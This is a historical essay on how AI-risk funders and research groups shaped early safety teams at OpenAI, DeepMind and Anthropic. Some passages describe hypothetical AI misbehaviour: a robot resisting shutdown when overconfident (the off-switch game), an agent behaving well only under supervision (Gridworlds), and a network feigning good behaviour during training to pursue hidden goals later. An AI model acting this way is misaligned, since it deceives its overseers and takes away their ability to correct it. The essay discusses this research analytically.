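Some of the testimony supported the board. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of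 Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If she was right, Toner and her colleagues had good reason to doubt what they were hearing about safety.

Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. He said that about 200 people there worked on safety. That figure includes staff who monitor how customers use the models, so it cannot be compared directly with the two researchers of 2017.

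On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whom to believe about safety. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI's largest early donors obtained little lasting control. In 2017 Musk asked for a majority of the shares in the planned company, initial control of its board, and the job of chief executive. The other founders refused, and he left. Open Philanthropy asked for only one board seat and got it, but within seven years its former director and his apparent successor had both left the board. Neither donor had much influence once OpenAI found investors with far more money.

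### Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 Christiano, one of the two researchers in Open Philanthropy's disclosure of 2017, became a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and which oversees safety across the whole of OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation said that he would attend the company's own board as an observer without a vote. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as a member of both boards.)

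OpenAI had a reason to appoint Christiano apart from any donor's influence. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general to add, within a year, a director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of how OpenAI has kept that agreement, notes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. It also objects that only he and Kolter, out of 11 foundation directors, are not also voting members of the company's board. The agreement guaranteed a seat for someone independent of the company, but OpenAI could have given it to someone who cared much less about AI risk.

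Christiano has become much more worried since his first years at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these figures were his own rough judgment and did not come from a precise model. His main fear was that AI systems would soon take over AI research and improve very quickly while companies were still training them in ways that could reward them for undermining human control.

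Christiano said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. This answers the kind of worry Ben Hoffman raised in 2017, although some people will still take Christiano's presence as an endorsement. Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify themselves.

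The appointment limits Christiano's work as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. He will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models.

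## Researchers from CHAI and MIRI who went to labs

While it held a seat on OpenAI's board, Open Philanthropy also funded two research groups in Berkeley that trained people in AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the University of California, and MIRI is an independent nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave the two groups about $32 million in total between 2016 and 2021, slightly more than it gave OpenAI.

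CHAI offered students a doctorate and well-known supervisors, while MIRI ran short courses and workshops for people who often had no background in AI research. CHAI opened in August 2016, a few months before DeepMind hired Krakovna, Leike and Ortega. A doctorate takes about five years, so CHAI could not train people in time for the first safety teams. MIRI was much older, but several of the people associated with it who joined labs in those years had only attended its events or written papers with its staff.

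### A centre at a major university

Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI under Stuart Russell. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, and Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he had plans for most of that money, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without a lot more. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy did not wait for the answer, which was months away and quite likely to be no. CHAI probably would not have opened in 2016 without the grant. Open Philanthropy could not show as clear an effect from its funding of FLI or OpenAI.

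Open Philanthropy funded CHAI mostly to help build the field of AI safety. It had studied how donors build new academic fields and found that successful donors very often paid for new university centres. A centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and would help establish the subject as a part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy also trusted Russell, and knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks it cared about. Still, it gave only a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

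According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years. This was more than double the earlier annual rate. Open Philanthropy said the money would let CHAI expand its research and student training. CHAI then had roughly 25 doctoral students, and Berkeley's AI admissions committee had noticed more applicants mentioning the centre.

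### Machines that are unsure what people want

In the "standard model" of AI, as Russell (2020) called it in *Progress Report*, designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that the objective is complete and correct. CHAI's students worked on an alternative in which the machine's only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and treats people's behaviour as evidence of them. The mathematical version is an "assistance game", in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them.

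In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, and his three advisers used this idea to study the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong had changed an agent's learning rule so that it would not learn to avoid being interrupted. The Berkeley group wanted the agent to have an incentive to let people stop it.

Suppose a household robot has a plan that it thinks its owner is 60% likely to want. If the owner wants it, the plan is worth 10, and if not, it is worth −10. The robot has three options:

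- **Act without asking:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switch itself off:** 0.
- **Propose the plan and leave the off switch working:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner will stop a bad plan.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the owner knows something it doesn't. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, it would expect 10 either way and gain nothing from the switch.

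Real owners also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, the third option is worth 10 × (0.6 − *e*), which is better than acting without asking if *e* is below 40%. But a robot that is 95% sure of its plan expects 9 from acting and 10 × (0.95 − *e*) from waiting, so it will wait only if the owner is wrong less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes like these, the robot defers only if it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

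This approach can therefore fail if the robot is too confident. Russell acknowledged that a machine with bad starting assumptions could wrongly conclude that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and then resist being shut down. He claimed only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem.

The problem came from MIRI. Russell credited the definition of incorrigibility to earlier work by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, and his co-authors. Andrew Critch, who moved from MIRI to CHAI, also brought unfinished work on when two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. MIRI had guessed the result but had trouble proving it rigorously enough for peer review. Critch published the proof in 2019, while at CHAI.

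Labs adopted only part of CHAI's model. In the method that OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, a machine learns from people's choices what they want, much as CHAI recommended. But the agent then pursues the predicted reward as if it were correct, and has no particular reason to defer to anyone. The labs probably left out the rest of the model because assistance games, CHAI's alternative, were not ready. In 2020 Russell still described the work of making them practical as in its first phase. OpenAI must have known about them, because Pieter Abbeel, one of Hadfield-Menell's advisers, worked there in 2016 and 2017.

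### CHAI's graduates

Rohin Shah began his doctorate in 2014, working on programming languages. He became convinced that building safe AI was important, and in the autumn of 2017, his fourth year, he switched subjects and joined CHAI. In his best-known paper there, he and his co-authors showed that a machine can learn about people's preferences from the state of a room, without seeing anyone act. An unbroken vase in a busy corridor, for example, suggests that people have taken care to walk round it. A robot that reasons this way is less likely to cause the side effects described in *Concrete Problems*.

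Shah also started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of new research. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, and he and his team had summarised almost 1,500 papers. That July, CHAI (2020) announced that he would join DeepMind as a research scientist. He now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

Shah already thought AI safety mattered when he arrived at CHAI. The centre gave him supervisors and colleagues in a new subject without making him start again elsewhere, which is almost exactly what Open Philanthropy had hoped a centre would do. He might have reached a lab anyway, as Daniel Ziegler did without finishing his doctorate. But Ziegler went as an engineer, and Shah's research and newsletter must have helped him become a leader in the field.

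Few of CHAI's other early graduates went to labs. In 2020 Russell listed four former students whom he expected to contribute to alignment. Dorsa Sadigh was a professor at Stanford, Jaime Fernández Fisac was starting at Princeton, Hadfield-Menell was due to start at MIT, and Shah was going to DeepMind. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, listed six people who had left for new posts between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, one of them a postdoctoral researcher. Shah and Hadfield-Menell are on both lists, so together they cover eight people. Six went to universities, one to the self-driving car company Cruise, and only Shah to a leading AI lab. (Cody Wild, a research engineer at CHAI, moved to Google Research in 2021, as CHAI (2021) reported, but apparently not to a safety team.)

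CHAI's summer interns reached labs sooner. Beth Barnes was in the first group, in 2017, which CHAI and MIRI had recruited through a joint advertisement. She later assisted DeepMind's chief scientist and then became a researcher at OpenAI, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Matthew Rahtz, an intern in 2018, became a research engineer at DeepMind. A few months at CHAI may have helped both of them get hired, but Barnes was already interested in the subject. As a student at Cambridge, she had co-founded a society, linked to CSER, that worked on humanity's long-run future.

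Open Philanthropy had wanted to build an academic field rather than supply labs, so one graduate in eight going to a lab was not necessarily a poor result. A professor at Stanford or MIT can train many more students than a researcher at DeepMind can. CHAI's annual workshop also grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when a little over half of the participants said it had led them to change their work significantly. Labs may well have gained more from these wider effects than from CHAI's own graduates, though only some years later.

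### MIRI's workshops and fellowships

MIRI tried to interest people in the subject much more quickly. Its forerunner had taken visiting fellows, including János Kramár in 2010. In June 2016 MIRI ran a 16-day summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. The 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and start-up founders. They spent four days on a reasoning retreat, two on a course about MIRI's research problems and three working on those problems in groups. Then they practised forecasting and met MIRI's researchers individually.

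MIRI used the programme partly to recruit its own staff. It had hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 group, according to its *2016 summer program recap* (2016). In August, MIRI (2016) announced that Abram Demski, who had attended both the summer programme and the 22-day series of talks it ran with FHI, would join its core research team.

That series of talks was for people already doing research and had closer links with the labs. Some participants built small test environments for the OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for training reinforcement-learning agents. One subject was whether people could safely interrupt an agent. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and MIRI's Jessica Taylor supplied some of the ideas. Jan Leike and Tom Everitt of the Australian National University led work on CHAI's assistance games. Everitt later helped write DeepMind's *AI Safety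 Gridworlds* and eventually joined the company.

MIRI did not employ Leike or Everitt. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* records that Leike had written a paper on game theory with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. His paid work on safety, however, was at FHI. Amodei and Olah were already at Google Brain. The event gave these four researchers a chance to exchange ideas, but it would be an exaggeration to call them MIRI's trainees.

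From 2018 MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality also ran four-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur described attending one as a job applicant. MIRI paid him for a two-day programming test and flew him to California, then turned him down half a week after the workshop. MIRI's recruiter replied that Arthur was a good programmer but did not yet know enough about AI safety, and that inviting him had been a gamble. An organiser added that the workshops were only partly for recruiting to MIRI, and that they hoped participants would go into many kinds of AI safety work.

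Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to pay programmers and other technical people who wanted to leave their jobs and spend three to six months moving into AI safety.

The clearest case of a MIRI employee moving to a lab is Evan Hubinger. He was a safety intern at OpenAI in 2019, joined MIRI's research staff later that year, and moved to Anthropic in 2023. Ramana Kumar, a MIRI collaborator who later joined DeepMind, published a paper with Fallenstein in 2015 on how a program that checks proofs could reason about itself.

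| Person | Connection | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Wrote a paper with MIRI staff and attended its 2016 talks | DeepMind, late 2016 |
| Tom Everitt | Attended MIRI's 2016 talks | DeepMind |
| Ramana Kumar | Wrote a 2015 paper with a MIRI researcher | DeepMind |
| Beth Barnes | CHAI intern, 2017 | DeepMind, then OpenAI |
| Matthew Rahtz | CHAI intern, 2018 | DeepMind |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI doctoral student, 2017–2020 | DeepMind, offer accepted by July 2020 |
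| Evan Hubinger | MIRI researcher from 2019 | Anthropic, 2023 |
| Michael Dennis | CHAI doctoral student, 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind, 2023 |
| Alex Turner | CHAI research fellow, 2022–2023 | Google DeepMind |
| Sam Toyer | CHAI doctoral student, 2018–2024 | OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins | CHAI doctoral student, 2019–2024 | OpenAI |

The last five moves came after ChatGPT, when labs were hiring far more people. They show that labs still wanted people from CHAI and MIRI, but they don't help explain how the first safety teams began. Among those who moved earlier, only Shah had spent years at either organisation.

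### Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in unusual depth. MIRI chose five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) and eight outside academics reviewed them, except for one that was still confidential, which only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme as a whole.

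MIRI called this programme Agent Foundations. Four of the five results, all except Fallenstein and Kumar's, were about "logical uncertainty", or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For instance, someone who can't calculate the trillionth digit of a number might reasonably give each digit a 10% chance. MIRI wanted a general theory of such judgments because even a very powerful machine would have to make them.

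The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

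MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the research was good, unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that was right, the review could not show much about the research's quality. Open Philanthropy partly accepted this and treated its own verdict as uncertain. It also wanted to recognise that MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, and it expected the grant to bring more technical people into the field.

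A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable, partly because nobody else was doing anything like it. It had also made more AI grants by then, so people were less likely to take a large one as a special endorsement. It gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

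### Why labs took up the arguments but not the research

Amodei and Christiano, who started OpenAI's safety team, had reviewed MIRI's research as advisers to Open Philanthropy. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, but even he chose to study how deep learning systems could learn from human feedback.

The research would have been hard to use at a lab in any case. A theorem about how a proof-checking program can trust its own conclusions does not help an engineer decide what to change when training a neural network. In 2016 only one member of MIRI's staff, Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning. That year MIRI also started a second research programme, on systems closer to existing ones, but Open Philanthropy was not confident that MIRI would do this work well.

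Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. MIRI's secrecy was probably also a problem. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who worked with MIRI, commented on Arthur's post that some of his own projects needed more outside feedback than they could get "behind closed doors".

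MIRI's arguments were easier to use because they did not depend on its mathematics. A researcher could accept that a machine might have a reason to resist being switched off, then study the problem in whatever system a lab was training. Hadfield-Menell modeled the problem as a game, and DeepMind built a test of it for learning agents. A programmer or mathematician who had become interested in AI risk through MIRI could also learn deep learning later, and a lab could offer better equipment and more colleagues. Ziegler, for example, chose OpenAI over MIRI.

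Hubinger's research suited a lab better than most of MIRI's because it was about trained networks. In 2019 he and four co-authors argued that ordinary training might produce a network that had its own goal and behaved well during training only so that it could pursue that goal later. MIRI had long worried about this kind of danger, but a lab could look for it in its own models, and this became Hubinger's job at Anthropic.

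## What the cases share and where they differ

In the seven cases, people in the AI risk community gave the labs money, staff, ideas or public support, and rarely asked for anything they could enforce. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that these contributions changed a lab's safety work.

| Case | What the community gave | What it asked in return | What the lab did | Evidence of an effect |
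|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's investments | Money for shares in DeepMind and Anthropic | No known safety terms; a seat for Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board | DeepMind's founders got a safety board from Google; Anthropic organised itself around safety research | Weak for DeepMind, moderate for Anthropic |
| Puerto Rico conference | Contacts and respectability | Signatures on an open letter | DeepMind's founders signed, and hired safety researchers in 2016 | Weak |
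| FLI's 2015 grants | About $7 million for researchers outside the labs | Research and yearly reports from the grantees | Labs later hired at least three grantees | Weak |
| FHI and DeepMind | Regular meetings, a co-author and a recruit | Nothing | Published a joint paper, built a test based on it and hired Leike | Strong for one line of research, weak for the team's existence |
| OpenAI's first safety researchers | Amodei and Christiano | A place to do safety research | Built its safety team around them | Strong for what the team studied, weak for whether there would have been a team |
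| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $30 million | A board seat and a share in overseeing safety | Gave Karnofsky the seat | Strong for the seat, weak for any change in safety work |
| CHAI and MIRI | Trained researchers and ideas | Nothing | Hired Shah, Hubinger and others | Moderate for individual careers, weak for the first teams |

The evidence of influence is stronger for people and ideas than for money. Stuart Armstrong's idea about interruption went from Oxford into a joint paper and then into a test at DeepMind, with a publication at each step. Shareholders and directors persuade in private, so their influence is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy asked for the most but has the least evidence of influence, and FHI's influence is the best documented even though it asked for nothing.

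All the labs in these cases built safety teams, so the cases can't show how often a lab had contact with the community and didn't build one. Yann LeCun of Facebook also signed the 2015 open letter, but none of the people in these cases went on to do safety research at Facebook.

### Who wrote the early safety papers

If the labs' safety researchers came mainly from the AI risk community, the author lists of their early papers should show it. Eight people at DeepMind wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017. At OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018). It proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise machines more capable than themselves. The three had tried the idea only on images of handwritten digits.

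In this count, a prior tie means a job, grant or fellowship from MIRI, FHI, CHAI, FLI or Open Philanthropy before the person joined the lab. Prizes, joint papers and invitations to events don't count, but the last column lists some of them.

| Author | Lab | Prior tie | Other contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | Researcher at FHI | Paper with MIRI staff |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | DeepMind | Co-founder of FLI | Helped run the Puerto Rico conference |
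| Tom Everitt | DeepMind | None known | Took part in MIRI and FHI's 2016 talks |
| Laurent Orseau | DeepMind | None known | Paper with Armstrong of FHI |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | None known | On the Puerto Rico organising committee |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind | None known | None known |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | None known | None known |
| Andrew Lefrancq | DeepMind | None known | None known |
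| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | FLI grant | Adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Adviser to Open Philanthropy | Reviewer for FLI |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | None known | None known |

Three of the eleven people, Leike, Krakovna and Christiano, clearly had a prior tie to the AI risk community or its funders. Amodei is a fourth if advising Open Philanthropy counts as a job. A looser definition that includes working with the community or attending its events adds Everitt, Orseau and Legg, for a total of seven. The share is slightly higher for the 2017 paper on human preferences, which researchers at the two labs wrote together and whose six authors include Leike, Christiano and Amodei.

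These are small numbers, and a published biography can easily omit a small grant. But the five organisations employed or funded only about a hundred people at the time, out of many thousands of machine-learning researchers, so even three in eleven is far more than chance would produce.

The community supplied a larger share of the ideas than of the authors. *AI Safety Gridworlds* presents eight problems in which the agent sees a reward, while the researchers score it with a hidden measure of what they want. In four of the problems, the reward and the hidden measure differ. For example, an agent might lose points for crossing a certain tile only when a supervisor is present, although the researchers want it to avoid the tile at all times. They compared this problem to diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

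The DeepMind researchers cited work by Armstrong or Amodei for all four of these problems. For the other four, where the reward and the hidden measure agree, they mostly cited ordinary machine-learning research. They also named four earlier attempts to turn worries about AI into technical problems: two from MIRI, the research priorities document from Puerto Rico, and *Concrete Problems*.

### Three explanations

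Three explanations are consistent with these counts. The AI risk community may have persuaded the labs to start safety teams. Founders who already shared the community's concerns may have hired its members because hardly anyone else had studied AI risk. Or the labs may have wanted safety teams mainly to attract researchers and reassure outsiders.

Legg and Altman were both worried about AI risk before their labs existed, which is evidence for crediting the founders with the safety teams. But neither had come to that worry alone. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. Altman had read Bostrom and taken advice from the community. The community may have had its largest effect on the labs before most of the seven cases, through writing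 and conversation that cost very little.

There is some early evidence that labs used safety to recruit. When Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released dangerous technology, he told Musk that the researchers' employment contracts would mention it, according to emails OpenAI published. He may have thought the promise would appeal to them, or he may just have wanted to bind them to it. Teams of two to four people also cost so little that they could have been mostly for show. But in 2016 the labs had few customers or regulators to reassure, and most of the machine-learning researchers they were competing for didn't care much about safety.

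Recruitment and reassurance matter more now. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that some of the people his organisation tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. Labs have commercial reasons to pay such salaries. Customers want models that behave well, and a large safety staff helps labs deal with governments.

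The founders' own worry best explains why the first teams existed. The community mostly determined what those teams studied, and reputation probably explains a growing part of their later expansion.

### The acceleration charge

The same people may also have made AI more dangerous by making it arrive sooner. In 2023, Remmelt Ellen asked what the community's funding of the labs had led to. Ellen answered in 2025, arguing that Amodei and his colleagues had in effect been "moderate accelerationists" who first scaled up OpenAI's language models and then founded a competitor.

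Ellen relied heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. By Hao's account, the safety researchers wanted bigger models for their own work. After the backflip experiment, Amodei hoped to use human feedback on a language model that could discuss people's values with them. His colleague Alec Radford had built GPT-1, but it was too limited. Amodei's researchers and Radford trained larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also worked out "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves with a model's size, its data and the computing power used to train it.

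Amodei then wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, although some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. He wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as it could but delay the release, so that it would have time to make the model safe before anyone caught up.

The delay was short. OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020 and opened GPT-3 to outside developers that June. Irving, who had moved to DeepMind in October 2019, had already circulated a memo there in favour of larger language models. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into them.

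Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, but its leaders did not combine their efforts on one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. This is decent evidence that OpenAI sped things up, but weaker evidence that the safety researchers in particular did, because Radford started the GPT series and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all backed the larger models. Ellen called the essay a one-sided case. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of its factual claims were wrong and that Hao was unreliable on Anthropic, but did not list the errors in detail.

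Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by damaging an early spirit of cooperation between AI developers. He said in a 2023 podcast that he had gone to a conference on AI risk, evidently the one in Puerto Rico, hoping that Musk's presence meant powerful people would finally act sensibly. The result was OpenAI, and he thought its plan to spread AI widely was close to the worst possible response, since anyone who obtained a carefully limited system could remove the limits.

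The link to Puerto Rico is loose, because it was Altman who proposed the lab to Musk, four months later. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman argues that the safest future seemed to be one that used AI for "individual empowerment", so the founders did see openness as a safety measure. OpenAI has since become much more secretive, which weakens Yudkowsky's complaint about openness. His complaint about competition has held up better, although sceptics doubt that the leading developers would have cooperated for long without OpenAI.

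Christiano has described the "hardware overhang", a common argument at OpenAI for moving fast early on. If AI research goes slowly while computer chips keep improving, a later breakthrough can run on far more hardware at once, which makes the change more sudden. In hindsight he thought this effect was real, and he guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety research the community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Ellen replied that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, and that anyone in a race can use the same excuse.

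If the amount of safety research done each year doubles every two years, half of all the research up to any date comes from the last two years. If powerful AI then arrives two years early, the world has only half as much safety research when it needs it. To make up the loss, the labs' early teams would have to have doubled the value of the rest. This rough calculation assumes that research is equally useful at every stage. But Berger reported that by early 2025, better models were making experimental safety research easier, so some of the lost years might not have been very productive.

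Tallinn answered the charge as it applies to investors. He wrote that well-known AI founders raise money easily, and that without him Anthropic would have raised the same amount from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He also gives more to safety groups as his wealth grows, and he thought the world would need those gifts most if AI progressed quickly. But he admitted that the criticism was fair when he considered what would happen if everyone in his position refused to invest. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signaling approval of its plans or acquiring a conflict of interest.

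Other defenders argue that if everyone worried about AI avoids the labs, the people who remain will be less careful, and progress will slow only a little. This argument holds only if worried employees behave differently from the people who would otherwise have their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, hiring people who take the danger seriously is not enough to slow a lab down.

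The charge that the AI risk community sped up AI development is much stronger against its people than against its money. Even a defender of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI guessed that staff motivated by effective altruism or concern for the long-term future had sped up the lab's work by six months to three years, and that the grant had made hardly any difference by comparison.

### The same people in several roles

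The community was so small that the same few people advised the funders, reviewed proposals, received grants and worked at the labs. Christiano received an FLI grant, advised Open Philanthropy, reviewed MIRI's research and worked at OpenAI. He later became a trustee of Anthropic and then a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Daniel Dewey helped write the Puerto Rico research agenda and run FLI's competition, then joined Open Philanthropy and helped assess the competition's results.

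*Concrete Problems* thanks 29 people for feedback or discussion, and the list gives a good picture of this circle. At least six came from the community's organisations, including Karnofsky, Dewey, Krakovna and Toby Ord. The list also includes Legg and Orseau of DeepMind, Sutskever and Brockman of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic. Informal posts by Christiano and a co-author inspired parts of the paper.

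Familiarity between funders and their advisers was useful because a funder with no expertise in machine learning needed advisers it trusted, and few people knew both the field and the arguments about AI risk. But the advisers' mistakes could spread to every organisation they advised, and few outsiders knew enough to correct them.

Open Philanthropy also supported many of the organisations best placed to criticise the labs. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 to FHI in March 2017, the same month Open Philanthropy published its grant to OpenAI. Later that year it increased its support for MIRI. It also paid the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, to provide CHAI with technical and administrative help that universities find hard to buy. It gave $55 million to start the Georgetown centre where Toner worked while she was on OpenAI's board. The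 centre's founder, Jason Matheny, later became an Anthropic trustee.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the page Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote explaining their grant before it was published, and staff at FHI and MIRI did the same with theirs. These reviews probably prevented factual errors, but they can't have encouraged blunt criticism. A researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 wrote two years later that people with inside experience of OpenAI and a negative impression of it felt constrained and conflicted about speaking publicly.

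Moves between funder and lab have continued. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after more than six years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He was speaking only for himself in the essay, but he showed it to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife now works for a training programme his organisation funds.

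### What this idea of safety left out

Scholars of AI ethics argue that this small circle gave the labs too narrow an idea of safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, criticizes the five problems.

*Concrete Problems* counts harm as an accident only if the designer did not intend the result. Under this definition, if a company builds a tool to watch its workers and the tool works as intended, even serious harm to the workers is not an accident.

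Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse and the effects on the economy as related problems that their paper left out, and said research on them was urgent. They also praised engineers who had mathematically verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system. But a lab that hired people to work on the paper's five problems would get a team that specialised in accidents. DeepMind's researchers chose their eight problems with very powerful future systems in mind, and said the problems might matter less until such systems existed.

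Older research on safety in aviation and hospitals was available to the early lab teams. Researchers in those fields have long studied how organisations cause accidents, a subject the teams hardly touched. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, cites studies from both fields alongside *Concrete Problems* and the debate paper.

Timnit Gebru's experience suggests that labs found some kinds of safety work easier to accept than others. She and her co-authors asked how big is too big for a language model, and she lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. OpenAI, meanwhile, was promoting Amodei as he built larger models. A lab can much more easily accommodate a safety researcher who wants to train and study a powerful model than one who thinks it should not train the model at all.

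Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has similarly criticized Anthropic. She said the company had focused too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little on harm from existing systems, such as a chatbot's ordinary errors. People have already used Claude for fraud and to try to write malicious software.

Yudkowsky made nearly the opposite complaint in 2023, saying that a company could easily hire an "AI safety team" and redefine safety as keeping its AI from saying naughty words. Each criticism can be right about a different part of the same lab. A company has good reasons to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, and it can study distant catastrophes without changing its current products. It has less reason to pay people to ask whether it should build or sell something at all.

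The community narrowed what the first teams studied, but the labs probably would not have built broader teams without it. In 2016 hardly anyone else was asking DeepMind or OpenAI to hire safety researchers, and both labs were more interested in future general AI than in their few existing products. The narrow focus became a bigger drawback once hundreds of millions of people were using the labs' systems.

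### The funders' own accounts

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has recently begun to describe its AI grants as a success. In his March 2026 letter, Berger lists them among the organization's biggest achievements and says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". That overstates its part in FLI's competition but better fits its part in the launch of CHAI. Berger does not list the OpenAI grant, which was by far the largest of the early ones.

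Berger's main example is a training programme for researchers, now called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project for some people connected with Stanford. It started with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time, accepting 4–7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full time on AI safety and security. Former fellows make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Many of them might have entered the field anyway, but the programme has probably supplied the labs with far more people than MIRI's workshops or FLI's grants did.

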